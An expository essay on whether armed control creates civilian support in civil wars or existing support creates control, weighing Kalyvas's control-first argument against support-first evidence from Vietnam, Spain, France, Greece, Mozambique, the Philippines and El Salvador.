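# Does control create civilian support in civil wars, or does support create control?

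## What control and support mean, and why the causal direction is disputed

In a civil war, civilians tend to cooperate with whichever armed group controls the place where they live. They pay its taxes, feed its fighters and withhold information from the other side. Scholars of civil war mostly accept that this pattern exists but disagree about what causes it. Control may lead people to cooperate, or armed groups may gain control where people already favored them.

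In April 1964 the American journalist Walter Lippmann said that South Vietnam's government, which was fighting the communist Vietcong insurgency, probably had the allegiance of no more than 30 percent of the people and controlled not much more than a quarter of the territory, even in daylight. Lippmann spent part of that year trying to talk US officials out of intervening, according to the dissertation *Walter Lippmann, Strategic Internationalism, the Cold War, and Vietnam, 1943-1967*, and both figures made the government look weak. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) quotes the remark in the chapters *A Theory of Irregular War I* and *II* of his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. He thinks the connection between allegiance and control is easy to see, though Lippmann may have thought the two figures were unrelated.

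The share of people who were loyal, 30 percent, is close to the share of land that Saigon controlled, a quarter, but on their own these figures prove rather little. A government that holds the cities holds many people on little land, and the totals don't show whether the loyal 30 percent lived in the quarter that Saigon controlled. The Harvard Crimson's *Viet Nam the Bases of Accommodation*, an essay from the war years, put the hard-core Vietcong population at perhaps 20 percent of the total and the people of the most heavily contested rural areas at another 20. It warned that these shares described who controlled the population, not whom the population supported.

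Even if loyal people did live where Saigon ruled, Saigon's soldiers may have made them loyal, or Saigon may have held on only where people were already loyal. If control creates loyalty, a government should first send troops and keep them there, whereas if loyalty determines who rules, it should win people over with political reform and economic development.

### Irregular war and control

Most of this argument concerns irregular war, which has no front lines and in which fighters hide among civilians. The incumbent is the government or occupying power, and the insurgent is the armed group that challenges its rule.

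Kalyvas sorts territory into zones by who can move about in it. The incumbent controls areas where government troops and officials travel safely day and night. Insurgents control areas where they keep those troops and officials out day and night, so that the government can neither collect taxes nor draft young men. The zone between these is contested. In parts of the German-occupied Soviet Union, for example, garrisons nominally held districts that partisans raided after dark, and in other parts neither side had enough men to command steady obedience. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, summarises a finer, five-step scale that separates contested places where one side predominates from those where neither does.

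Control is the extent to which one armed actor rules a place exclusively. The definition has to leave out what residents think of their ruler. If control meant rule that people accept, control and support would go together by definition and there would be nothing to explain. Civilian behaviour still affects how control is measured, however. One measure is whether a patrol can walk safely through a village at night, which depends partly on whether somebody in the village tells the other side that it is coming.

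Insurgents who dress and live like farmers are very hard to find. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. He calls the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians the "identification problem". In statistics, "identification" refers to an unrelated problem that civil war researchers also face, separating a causal effect from a correlation.

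### Support as attitude and as action

People who argue about popular support often mean different things by it. Attitudinal support is what people privately prefer. Behavioural support is what they do for an armed actor, such as informing, paying, hiding fighters or enlisting. Collaboration, in this literature, is anything civilians do that helps an armed actor, whatever their motive. The term is used here without the disgrace attached to it since the Second World War.

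In an account that Kalyvas reproduces, a rice farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa might sit through a midnight rally, acting the outraged peasant for a communist organiser. The next morning he would send his children to the new government school and vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong then reported that 90 percent of the villagers had actively taken up their cause, while the village chief reported turnout above 95 percent and near-unanimous votes for anti-communist candidates. Both reports may have accurately counted what people did, but neither is evidence of what the farmer wanted.

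Civil war gives people strong reasons for preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference they do not hold privately. Private evidence can therefore contradict what observers assumed. In December 1943 the censors of Vichy, the French regime that collaborated with Germany, opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts the regime listed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and only 142 were sympathetic. However, letter-writers who suspected a censor would also have been careful about what they wrote.

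Observers who favoured one side, whether the rebels or the government, took civilians' help for that side as sincere and help for the other as coerced. The same behaviour fits both interpretations, which is a large part of why the argument over Vietnam went on so long.

Few people do anything risky for either side. Kalyvas cites a "five percent rule", that about 5 percent of a population are active, militant supporters. He also cites a count across seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962, in which strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7 percent. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood found far more in the parts of El Salvador she studied, where about a third of the peasants who had not fled supported the insurgents. But most people in most wars seem to have weak preferences and a strong wish to survive. An armed group needs little from them, and at minimum needs them not to betray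 it.

Defection is active collaboration with the rival of the actor in control. Kalyvas lists three forms: noncompliance, informing and switching sides. Noncompliance is the mildest, and includes complaining, dodging taxes, shirking and fleeing, whether by individuals or whole villages. It fits the definition awkwardly, since a man who hides his rice from one army has not necessarily given it to the other, but armed groups often treat it as help for the enemy. Informing is a private act by an individual, and a few informers can be enough. The Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government held. Because informers work in secret, a village can look loyal to its ruler while a few residents pass on information that gets the ruler's men killed. Switching sides usually happens in the open, as when fighters join the opposing army or a village raises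 a militia against the rebels.

### Four ways control and support can coincide

If a researcher with good data found that villages under insurgent rule support the insurgents more than government-held villages do, at least four explanations would fit the finding.

Control may change what people do or what they believe. Someone who meets the ruler's armed men every day has good reason to pay up and keep quiet, and habit can grow into real attachment. In Cotzal, Guatemala, villagers ended up in a civil patrol they had not wanted, and the anthropologist David Stoll, whom Kalyvas cites, saw it become an institution of solidarity. A change in behaviour is much easier to show than a change in belief, and it does not prove that beliefs have changed.

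Support can also create control. Fighters need food, shelter and warning of patrols, and a group that gets these from residents can outlast a richer enemy. "Without the community we were irrelevant," said a former member of the IRA, the armed republican group in Northern Ireland. The historian Vladimir Brovkin likewise argued that, in the Russian Civil War, an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless the population had resented the previous administration. Kalyvas quotes this argument to dispute it, but it is a serious one. Such a rapid conquest may be evidence of that resentment, though a collapsing opponent would also explain it.

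Confounders, third factors that affect both control and support, also make the causal direction hard to establish. People in a remote district with no clinic or police post have a grievance against the state, and rebels there have room to operate. Rebel control and support for the rebels would both be high there even if neither affected the other. Rubin notes in a dissertation on rebel rule that earlier research used identity politics, economic conditions and geography to explain where rebels gain territory, and each of these could plausibly shape loyalties too. In South Vietnam, religious and ethnic minorities, roughly 20 percent of the population by the Crimson essay's count, sided with Saigon. Where such a group lives apart from its neighbours, its identity may explain both which side it supports and which side can control its villages.

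In *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War*, a study of the communist insurgency in the Philippines, Rubin (2019) argues that a community's ability to organise itself helps rebels gain control where the state is absent. Where the state provides services, the same ability lets villagers demand more than the rebels can provide, which keeps the rebels away.

Real cases mix these accounts. When the RENAMO insurgents came to the Mariri area of northern Mozambique, the local chief welcomed them before they could protect him, because government policy had alienated him. Support seems to have come first here. But RENAMO had also chosen the area for its distance from towns, its thick forest, its water and a mountain full of caves. It is hard to say what would have happened if either the chief's support or the forest had been missing.

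The last account does not require anyone to change sides. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 40 prefer the insurgents and 60 prefer the government. The insurgents capture the village, kill 5 government supporters and cause another 35 to flee. Of the 60 people left, 40 prefer the insurgents, so support for the new rulers has risen from 40 percent to 67 percent. If the insurgents then settle 20 sympathisers in the empty houses, it rises to 75 percent. Meanwhile, the 35 who fled have moved to a government-held town of 100 people, where their arrival raises support for the government from 50 percent to 63 percent. A survey of both places would show a strong link between control and support, but a researcher who traced the original residents would find that none had changed sides because of who controlled the area.

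Adam Lichtenheld, who compiled data on strategic displacement in 166 civil wars, found that armed groups often uproot civilians to sort them by loyalty. In *Social Control in Civil Wars*, Corinna Jentzsch and Abbey Steele (2023) object that theories based on territory tend to assume a stable population, when people can move and armed groups can expel them, concentrate them in one place or bring in new ones. In Colombia, paramilitaries resettled farmland that they had emptied years earlier. When Mozambique's government had to give up a town, it tried to persuade the inhabitants to leave with it, and RENAMO threatened to kill those who did. Jentzsch and Steele add that a group may gain control over people through taxes and courts before it holds any territory.

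Kalyvas's account does include flight, as a new ruler's opponents flee, are silenced or switch sides. All three outcomes make the village quieter, so the ruler has little reason to distinguish between them, but researchers must do so to learn whether control changes the people who live under it.

### If a village changes hands tomorrow

A supposed cause is endogenous when the outcome affects it, or when something else affects both. If people's sympathies helped decide who rules their village, control is endogenous to support, and comparing villages under different rulers will not measure the effect of control. Support is endogenous to control if the ruler's presence changed it, and both can be true at once. Kalyvas has little doubt that control and collaboration reinforce each other. His control-first claim is that armed strength generally matters more than prewar preferences, increasingly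 so as a war goes on. The support-first claim gives more weight to the loyalties people already had.

The two claims differ most clearly in what they predict for a village that changes hands. Suppose that the army drives out the insurgents for reasons unconnected with the villagers, and that no villagers leave. On the control-first view, the people who fed the insurgents last month will soon be paying the army and informing for it, and they will switch back if the insurgents return in strength. Their private opinions may change later, or never. The support-first view predicts that they will keep helping the insurgents when they can do so safely. They will obey the army by day but give it few useful tips, and the army will have to keep soldiers there to watch the village.

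*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) starts from an extreme version of the support-first view. It models two forces that draw on the population for manpower and intelligence, and it assumes that allegiance depends on tribe, class and ideology and stays fixed throughout the revolt, even under occupation. In the model, a force holding hostile territory is therefore busy policing it, and a liberating force fights better than a subjugating one. Because the model assumes fixed loyalties, its results cannot count as evidence that loyalties are fixed.

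If a confounder explains the pattern, the army's arrival should have little effect on civilian support, because the hills, the ethnic makeup and the history of neglect remain the same.

Villages usually change hands for reasons connected with the people in them. Commanders go where they expect help, and a village may fall because an informer has already talked. Checking whether control or collaboration shifts first is of limited help, because civilians try to guess the winner. People who see an army coming may start to help it before it arrives, and their help will then look like the cause of a takeover they were only expecting. Researchers therefore need a takeover that happened for reasons unrelated to the villagers. A research design meant to separate a causal effect from correlation is called an identification strategy.

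## The historical case that control produces collaboration

Takeovers of that kind are rare, but the best-known argument that control comes first does not depend on them. Kalyvas makes this argument, mostly from historical cases, in chapter 5 of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. He explains how control could produce cooperation and gives a reason to think that civilians' opinions have little effect on who gains control.

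His Proposition 1 is that the more control an armed actor has in a place, the higher the rate of collaboration with that actor and the lower the rate of defection. This describes only a correlation, and his causal claim comes from the sequence of events he uses to explain it.

In this sequence, insurgents fight for a locality (t0) and gain control of it through force, existing local sympathy, or both (t1). More people then collaborate with them (t2). The army counterattacks, drives the insurgents out by purely military means and takes control (t3). People then collaborate with the army, even though they may have preferred the insurgents (t4). If the army stays a long time, their preferences may also shift towards it (t5).

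Everything up to t2 fits either theory. The argument depends on t3 and t4, where control changes for a reason unrelated to local sympathies and civilians' behaviour then changes to match. Kalyvas assumes that the army wins by military means alone, though real armies often do not. The step to t5 is the most tentative, and he says only that preferences may "possibly" shift.

He also concedes that some combination of prewar preferences and military resources decides who controls what at the start. But he rejects the idea that control comes only from collaboration and never shapes it. He also rejects what he calls the "median voter" view, that the map of control follows majority opinion. In Bosnia, the Muslims had an advantage in numbers but could not turn it into military strength. In Spain, except partly in Catalonia and the Basque Country, prewar politics was a poor guide to which side held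 which areas in the first months of the civil war.

In his account, fear increasingly outweighs preference in determining which side people help as a war goes on, because armed groups have less to offer and more to threaten with. Fighting ruins local economies, and a benefit is worth little if the other side may kill you for accepting it. In Vietnam's Mekong Delta, the Vietcong could redistribute land that wealthier peasants had fled, but the danger that drove the owners out also made the land unsafe to farm. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962 but later often relied on a compulsory draft.

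Grievances still matter in this account, but they lead to revolt only where there is an armed group to join. Thousands of Mozambicans joined RENAMO because it let them destroy the new villages into which the government had moved them, but they joined only after RENAMO had shut the army out. Tanzanians disliked their government's new villages just as strongly, yet no insurgent group challenged the state there and no revolt followed. The comparison supports the claim that grievance alone is not enough, but it doesn't show whether RENAMO would have found thousands of recruits if the villages had been popular.

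### Seven paths from control to collaboration

Kalyvas describes seven ways control can produce collaboration: coercion, monitoring, protection from the rival, belief that the ruler will win, benefits, growing up under one ruler, and reputations that become self-fulfilling. Only some of these could change people's minds.

Control can produce collaboration through coercion. "Those with arms give the orders," a Nicaraguan peasant said. In Valdemora, a Spanish village near the front lines, the mayor demanded an equal share of food from every family and sent it to whichever troops were camped in the hills. A few people in the area had refused such demands in 1936, and the troops killed them. Villagers later told the anthropologist Susan Freeman that those people had wasted their lives. Kalyvas thinks the direct effect of violence matters less than its indirect effect, which is to make the other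 ways that control produces collaboration possible.

Monitoring raises the chance that the ruler will catch a defector, even if nobody's opinion of the ruler improves. An army that holds a village can register its inhabitants, list its households and question strangers. A 1942 German report from the occupied Soviet Union recommended putting reliable mayors and local policemen in places that troops had just cleared, because they screened new arrivals and so stopped new partisan bands from forming. The Vietcong dismantled the same kind of system in the Mekong Delta, starting with the government's posts. Once these were neutralised, the government stopped receiving tips, and without tips its larger units became ineffective.

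Shielding means protecting collaborators from the other side. In parts of occupied Ukraine, people who might have helped the Germans had no garrison nearby to protect them from partisan reprisals, and some villages had not yet seen a German soldier. In Long An, a province near Saigon, many people sympathised with the communists before 1960 but kept their distance while the government was present. Once the government's local agents had gone, far more people joined the Party and its groups. Control changed their behaviour by freeing them to act on a preference they already had. Long An therefore supports both theories, since the government's departure would have brought in few willing recruits if people there had disliked the Party.

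People can expect an army to win while wishing it would lose. In a partly autobiographical novel by Beppe Fenoglio, Italian peasants help the anti-Fascist partisans cheerfully while victory seems near, and grudgingly after the partisans lose at Alba. Between 10 and 20 percent of Soviet partisans in 1944 had earlier collaborated with the Germans. A British military attaché who visited the Peloponnese in southern Greece in February 1949 reported that civilians were surly for the first few days after government troops arrived, but became cooperative and more willing to give information once they realised that this time the troops meant to stay.

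An armed group can deliver benefits only where it holds territory, and those benefits could win real gratitude or only change behaviour. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they had control, which was not necessarily where landlords treated peasants worst. Rents in the Mekong Delta fell as Vietcong control rose, and peasants near main roads and military posts paid much more. Rents are unlikely to have determined where the roads ran, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that control affected rents and not the reverse. This doesn't show whether the tenants who paid less became grateful to the Vietcong.

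Growing up under one ruler is the path most likely to form political beliefs, because the ruler controls what young people hear. Kalyvas borrows the term "mechanical ascription" for this from the anthropologist Joseba Zulaika, who found that in the Basque village of Itziar most young men simply obeyed the official army's orders. In many parts of South Vietnam, the Vietcong had been the effective government for more than twenty years, and joining them was ordinary. Recruits' relatives also collaborated, since a mother might smuggle food to her son whatever her politics. Kalyvas also cites an IRA man from Coalisland, in Northern Ireland, whose family could not make sense of the question of why he had joined. That example fits badly because British forces still operated in Coalisland, so the IRA's appeal there can't have come from exclusive control.

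Finally, control can produce collaboration because outsiders assume that residents support whichever group holds their town. This reputation can make residents depend on the group before they become loyal to it. On the Philippine island of Leyte, the Japanese garrisoned the town of Tacloban during the Second World War, and guerrillas concluded that anyone who lived there was pro-Japanese. Some said they would kill any Tacloban man they caught. Residents came to fear the guerrillas, whatever they had thought of the Japanese. In a Colombian town that the authorities believed was wholly behind the guerrillas, the historian Mary Roldán found that this suspicion strengthened local identity and a sense of common purpose.

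These differences affect what should happen when a ruler leaves. Cooperation should collapse within weeks if it came mostly from coercion, monitoring and the expectation of victory, but some loyalty should remain if a generation grew up under the ruler. In most of the chapter's cases, behaviour changed quickly after control changed, as we would expect if control affected behaviour without changing opinions.

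### Military strength, geography and the cities

All seven paths could operate even if armed groups only captured villages that already liked them, so the control-first claim also needs control to be largely independent of preferences. Kalyvas argues that control depends mainly on military effectiveness, which often depends on geography, and political opinions are unlikely to have shaped that. Governments tend to hold towns, plains and main roads, while insurgents tend to hold mountains, forests, swamps and places near a friendly border. He accepts that terrain and loyalty reinforce each other where an ethnic minority lives clustered in rugged country.

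His best evidence is about cities. Governments usually hold them, even when the residents favour the rebels, and rebels base themselves in remote countryside, even when the people there dislike them. Towns are easier to police because a garrison can enforce a curfew and its officers can meet informers regularly. An army that has to watch hundreds of scattered hamlets must split into small detachments that guerrillas can ambush.

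The Southern towns that Union troops garrisoned during the American Civil War were full of people who hated them and who were short of food, fuel and housing. Yet the historian Stephen Ash concluded that these townspeople posed less of a threat to the Union army than anyone else in the occupied South. When communist guerrillas attacked the Greek town of Edessa, a leftist stronghold, its people did not help them, and the government's soldiers never had to worry about an attack from behind. This is evidence against the support-first view, which predicts that sympathisers will act when their side arrives. The evidence would be weaker if the most committed leftists had already joined the guerrillas or gone to prison.

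In the occupied Soviet Union, townspeople were more likely than villagers to dislike the Germans, yet the partisan movement was mostly rural. Election returns from the Peloponnese show that the right was stronger in the mountains and the left and centre-left in the plains and towns. This pattern reversed during the war, when the left-wing insurgents did best in the mountains.

A city may have been quiet only because resistance was hopeless. The proposition is about how often civilians collaborate, and the townspeople Ash describes seem to have done little for the Union army beyond refraining from armed revolt.

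The pattern also has exceptions, and Kalyvas explains one of them too easily. Insurgents held the Iraqi cities of Ramadi and Samarra for periods after the American invasion of 2003. He takes this as a sign that the United States had too few troops, and a Marine commander said much the same. They were probably right. But if we treat every rebel-held city as proof that the government had too few soldiers, no city could count against the theory. Testing it would require an estimate of how many soldiers are enough, made before anyone knows who won.

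Terrain affects civilian life as well as military operations. Kalyvas associates rural life with norms of solidarity that discourage denunciation, traditions of rebellion, and subsistence farming, which favours armed resistance more than wage labour does. Each of these could make people more willing to help insurgents even if the insurgents had no military advantage in the hills. Geography would then be a confounder, and the fact that opinions cannot change terrain would not settle whether control creates support or support creates control.

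A study of northern Greece comes closer to separating the effect of control from that of earlier loyalties. A village's distance from the town where the occupation side had its main base predicted almost perfectly how many of its men joined the communist-led resistance between 1942 and 1944, with more joining from more distant villages. The communist share of the vote in 1936 was a bad predictor, though prewar politics seemed to explain the remaining differences among villages at the same distance. This roughly fits Kalyvas's fuller account, in which control has most of the effect and earlier loyalties have some.

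However, a vote for the communists in 1936 is a poor measure of how a person felt about the German occupation six years later. The same problem weakens a French example. Communist guerrillas did very well in the department of Lot, where communist candidates won only 4,183 of 30,293 votes in 1936, but many people who would never have voted communist may have wanted the Germans out. Old election results predict behaviour badly when a war raises an issue that was not on the ballot, even if people act entirely on their preferences.

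Nicaragua avoids part of this difficulty because the same movement was first the insurgent and then the government. In the 1970s, many mountain areas supported the Sandinista insurgents against the Somoza government. In the 1980s, the Sandinistas governed and held the towns, and many of the same mountain areas supported the contras, the rebels fighting against them. Kalyvas calls this a type of natural experiment. Similarly, in Mozambique, RENAMO's rebellion against the FRELIMO government grew in the areas where FRELIMO's own rebellion against the Portuguese had been strong.

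Fixed loyalty to a party cannot explain either reversal, but a lasting dislike of whoever governs from the capital could. The Sandinistas had also changed. In office they moved peasants by force, which they could not do as guerrillas, and a farmer who had fed them in 1978 could have turned against them for that reason alone.

### Cases where sympathy and control pull apart

*The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023), a retrospective essay, counts 46 conflicts in the book's bibliography, from the Peloponnesian Wars to Afghanistan. But Kalyvas calls the book's evidence from these wars anecdotal and offers it to show that the argument is plausible. In his 2012 article, he says he could test the theory's predictions only in the Greek Civil War.

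Because the author chose the examples, their breadth is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who searches 46 wars for villages that followed their rulers will find dozens, even if half of all villages did the opposite. The chapter gives no count of places that kept helping the side that had lost control. Many of its witnesses are also officers and officials, who had a professional interest in reporting that people would cooperate if more troops came.

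Clayton, Gissel and colleagues (2011), in *The Method Makes the Manuscript*, call such anecdotes "obviously not definitive" but probably the only approach open to a book built on one in-depth case. They also see some indication that control creates allegiance in the fact that four of Kalyvas's 215 Greek interviewees changed sides during the war, all from left to right. This is weak evidence, since only four people switched and all of them joined the side that eventually won.

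Both theories predict that people who like the insurgents and live under their control will help them, so studying more of these cases would not show which theory is right. The useful cases are those where people came under a ruler they had not favoured. For these, a researcher needs evidence of their sympathies from before the takeover and of what they did afterwards.

Much of the material in the chapter lacks a record of people's loyalties before soldiers arrived. The historian John Shy found that during the American Revolution loyalism flourished wherever British forces were strong enough to penetrate, such as along the coast and in the Hudson and Mohawk valleys. He called this "a pattern of raw power". Without a record of earlier loyalties, the pattern could also be explained by the British going where they already had supporters.

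British and Greek reports from the Peloponnese in mid-1947 described people in Laconia as nationalists who were willing to help against the communist guerrillas, but who were losing heart and giving in because the government was too weak to protect them. They were yielding to the side that had control even though they sympathised with the other. The help that people in the region gave the army in 1949 is weaker evidence that control produces collaboration, because by then many of them were helping the side they had preferred all along.

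#### Ille-et-Vilaine, 1795

The villages of Ille-et-Vilaine, a department in Brittany, provide better evidence than most cases. In July 1795, while royalist rebels fought the French Republic across the west of the country, the authorities assessed each village's political allegiance. The historian Roger Dupuy compared these assessments with the preferences the villages had expressed between 1789 and 1792. He found that the earlier preferences predicted allegiance less well than the local military balance and the village's position. When the rebels took over the countryside, all the neutral villages and many staunchly republican ones turned counter-revolutionary.

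Dupuy had a record of opinion from before the takeover, and if support came first, the republican villages that turned should have held out. But conscription and a campaign against the Catholic Church came between the two measurements, and both could have turned villagers against the Republic without any action by the rebels. The assessors were republican officials, some of whom were asking for troops, so they had reason to describe a village as patriotic at heart but hard to reach.

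The third problem is that people moved. According to the entry for Bais, a large commune that had shown "all the energy of patriotism", its patriots would have to abandon their homes and the commune would go over to the rebels unless more forces came. Part of the shift may therefore have come from a change in who lived there.

#### A Spanish town and its Easter duties

The best evidence in the chapter for a change in belief comes from a small town in northern Spain that the anthropologist Carmelo Lisón-Tolosana studied. The town was deeply divided before the civil war and fell within the zone of the Nationalists, the rebels fighting the Spanish Republic. The local Republican leadership was destroyed in the first days. The Nationalists then drafted all the young men, whatever their families' politics, and sent them to fight the Republic.

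The Nationalists identified themselves with the Church, which requires Catholics to confess and take communion around Easter. In the town, 302 people failed to fulfil this duty in 1936, before the war, compared with 58 in 1937.

The fall alone is weak evidence about people's faith or politics, because everyone in a small town can see who goes to communion, and in 1937 staying away was dangerous. Kalyvas attributes the initial drop to repression and fear. The figures are also counts of people, and some of the 302 must have been dead, in hiding or at the front, so the numbers would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had changed their habits.

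The stronger evidence is about the next generation. Lisón-Tolosana found that the people who held power in the town before the war had been split between Republicans and Nationalists, while the generation after them was united behind the Nationalists. Kalyvas concludes that fear had produced real and lasting identities. Growing up under Nationalist rule would explain this change well, and so would fighting for the Nationalists as a conscript. But Franco, the Nationalist leader, ruled Spain until 1975, so any Republicans in the younger generation had reason to hide their views for decades.

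How the town came under Nationalist rule also matters, because researchers want cases in which the takeover was unconnected with local opinion. Kalyvas writes that most Spanish towns and villages ended up on one side of the line or the other by accident. If so, they come close to what researchers want. Wage earners in the Republican zone offer a rough parallel on the other side, since 80 to 85 percent of them joined a party or union only after the war had begun, and for practical reasons. But Kalyvas only asserts that the zones were accidental, and he allows exceptions for Catalonia and the Basque country.

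The Spanish Civil War also differs from the irregular wars that the theory is mainly about. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, exclude it from a related argument about insurgency because it was a conventional war, in which civilians under attack could not switch their support to the rival side. The Spanish town shows what can happen when one side has complete and lasting control, but it is a poor guide to what happens in a village that guerrillas visit at night.

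#### Refugees in South Vietnam

Vietnam's refugees are the clearest example of people whose behaviour differed from their sympathies. During the war, the South Vietnamese government and the United States forced many peasants out of areas where the Vietcong were strong and into camps on government-held land. Kalyvas relies on Louis Wiesner's review of the surveys and research, which found that this made many of the peasants resentful enough to become Vietcong sympathisers and brought some Vietcong organisers into the camps with them.

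Yet the camps never became a security problem for the government. According to American reports, most refugees tended to cooperate with the authorities, and the Vietcong treated the camps as a threat and sometimes bombed them. The refugees had more reason to hate the government than before, but they helped its enemies less. On Wiesner's evidence, control shifted their behaviour in the government's favour while, if anything, worsening their opinion of it, which is hard to explain if attitudes determine behaviour.

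Human Sciences Research's *A Study of Mass Population Displacement in the Republic of Viet-Nam* (1969) gives some idea of what cooperation meant. Its researchers interviewed the heads of 498 households that the government had moved by force and of 593 that had moved voluntarily. Among the forced evacuees, 93 percent said they would go to a local government official for advice on a decision, and 94 percent rated their site fully secure. But between 75 and 95 percent at each site thought their lives were worse than before, and few took much part in local political and social institutions.

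The interviewers worked for a US Defense Department contractor and had help from a South Vietnamese military agency, so evacuees had strong reason to sound cooperative. Evacuees living in a government camp also had few other people to ask for advice. Their answers are good evidence of compliance but poor evidence of active help, such as informing on the Vietcong.

According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, a later study by the historian Sam Vong found deep resentment among villagers who had lost their ancestral land and received no farmland in its place. START concludes that forced displacement did not help the government secure the population's support. This contradicts Kalyvas only if "support" means a favourable attitude towards the government, since he claims that the refugees cooperated without one.

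The more serious difficulty is that resettlement changes much more than who rules a person. Among forced evacuees aged 15 to 49, there were 38 men for every 100 women, compared with 70 among the voluntary refugees. The missing men may have been dead, in one of the armies or still in the hills with the Vietcong. The camps therefore held few of the people most likely to fight, and would probably have been quiet under any ruler. Some of the peace that Wiesner described may reflect who was in the camps rather than the effect of control.

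The move also took away peasants' means of helping the Vietcong. In their villages, they could hide a fighter, spare some rice or keep silent about a tunnel. In the camps, the share of households that lost access to farmland ranged from 35 to 100 percent across sites, unemployment rose from 7 percent to 49 percent, and 98 percent of evacuees received government aid. Dependence on that aid may have kept people cooperative even where few soldiers were watching them. The camps are therefore a weak basis for predicting what people would do if an army captured their village and left them on their land. Kalyvas could fairly reply that withholding benefits and removing opportunities are part of how control works, but an army that leaves villagers on their land does less of both.

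Human Sciences Research judged that forced relocation had done relatively little damage to the Vietcong and had not, on balance, been an effective way to pacify the countryside. If control reliably turned the enemy's supporters into the government's own, relocation should have worked better. The result is easier to explain if the government gained the obedience of the people it moved while the Vietcong kept many of its fighters.

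## The case that existing support produces control

Insurgents usually have fewer men, less money and worse weapons than the government, and they survive because the government can't find them. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. Kalyvas notes in *A Theory of Irregular War I* that in 1993 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, spent 44 percent of its budget countering the IRA, which had about 600 fighters and perhaps £5 million to spend. According to the support-first argument, civilians decide how long a weak group can last against a strong one, because they often know where its members are.

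### What civilians give and withhold

An army that learns where a guerrilla unit sleeps can destroy it in a night. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action, and a neighbour who reported strangers in a barn could do as much damage as a traitor inside. According to a German manual from the same war, partisan bands could not last long among people on good terms with the Germans. Insurgents therefore benefit greatly when civilians keep quiet, but this silence is poor evidence of sympathy because people also keep quiet out of fear.

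Civilians also supply recruits, food, shelter and money. In the villages where the New People's Army (NPA), the armed wing of the Philippine communist party, was strongest, its local organisers collected food and taxes and reported on soldiers' movements. Where it was weak, its fighters only passed through, and residents fed them out of custom or fear. These descriptions come from interviews in *Rebel Territorial Control, Governance, and Political Accountability in Civil War* (Rubin 2018), the dissertation that preceded the article on the Philippines.

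Some places are also easier to hold than others. A rebel group that takes a village exposes itself to a stronger army, spreads its fighters more thinly and has to settle disputes and keep order. Many groups take territory anyway. Rubin cites a count that found about 34 percent of rebel groups controlled territory, even with a very high bar for inclusion. Given the risks, a group has good reason to prefer villages where residents will warn it of patrols and pay their taxes without constant supervision.

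Three different claims follow from this, and they are easily confused. Armed groups may go to places where people already sympathise with them. Sympathy may help a group survive in a place it entered for other reasons. And a village's ability to organise may matter whatever its people think of the rebels, since neighbours who can act together can feed a guerrilla unit efficiently or bargain hard with it. If a group chose its bases for their caves but survived only where the locals liked it, prewar opinion would not help us predict where the group first appeared, but it would help a good deal in predicting where it was five years later.

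### How rebels choose where to go

There is fairly direct evidence that the Philippine communists studied villages before trying to control them. The party first sent political organisers to make contacts, identify local leaders, find out who had grievances and estimate how much tax the village could pay. An army colonel told Rubin that the NPA sometimes ran a formal study, called a Social Integration and Class Analysis, to learn which services a community lacked, who was influential and who favoured the government. The colonel's army was fighting the NPA, but historical accounts of the party describe similar methods. Surveys in Afghanistan have also found that civilians' attitudes help predict where insurgents attack.

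The organisers weighed local sympathy alongside the tax base and the strength of nearby troops, so their scouting shows that local opinion mattered but not how much. They may have preferred an indifferent village in the hills to a friendly one next to a barracks.

The same difficulty affects the Mozambican case of Mariri, where a disaffected chief welcomed RENAMO to a district of thick forest and caves. The anthropologist Christian Geffray, whose fieldwork is the source for this case, was right to take the chief's grievance seriously. But the government had stripped chiefs of authority across the country, and a grievance that many chiefs shared cannot explain why RENAMO settled with this one. The forest may have mattered more. To find out, we would need to know what happened to equally angry chiefs in open country near a garrison, and whether RENAMO also settled in forests where the chief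 was content with the government. If RENAMO needed both a willing chief and good cover, we cannot single out one of them as the real cause of its control.

### Help for rebels who could not protect their helpers

The control-first account has most trouble explaining why people help insurgents in places the insurgents don't securely hold, where the army may arrive the next day and punish them. If people mainly want to survive, they should stay neutral, or at least do no more than the nearest armed man demands.

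During El Salvador's civil war, some peasants in contested areas gave food and information to the FMLN, the guerrilla coalition fighting the government. According to Wood's *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, they risked their lives and stood to gain no more than neighbours who gave nothing. Wood relied mainly on participants' own accounts, as she describes in *Ethnographic Research in the Shadow of Civil War*. Over many years during and just after the war, she collected oral histories from peasants who had supported the insurgency and from others who had not. She also interviewed commanders on both sides. She concluded that supporters acted for moral and emotional reasons.

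Expecting the rebels to win doesn't explain this help very well. A summary of the interviews in *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96* describes taking part as an expression of outrage and defiance whose force "was not negated by the unlikeliness of victory". Some supporters had joined a movement for economic reform before the war because they believed social justice was God's will. Others turned to the guerrillas as government violence grew worse. The latter group's support was sincere, but it came from the war, so a survey of political loyalties taken ten years earlier might have missed it.

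People who once risked their lives for a cause may remember their motives as purer than they were, and Wood could interview only survivors. Most peasants in the areas she studied did not support the insurgents. She also found that some people's decisions depended on how many others they expected to take part. Collaborating became safer and more satisfying as more people did it. Wood describes this as a coordination game, in which it made sense to continue only while enough others did. So a village where most people help the rebels may contain a few who would have helped alone and many who would stop if their neighbours stopped.

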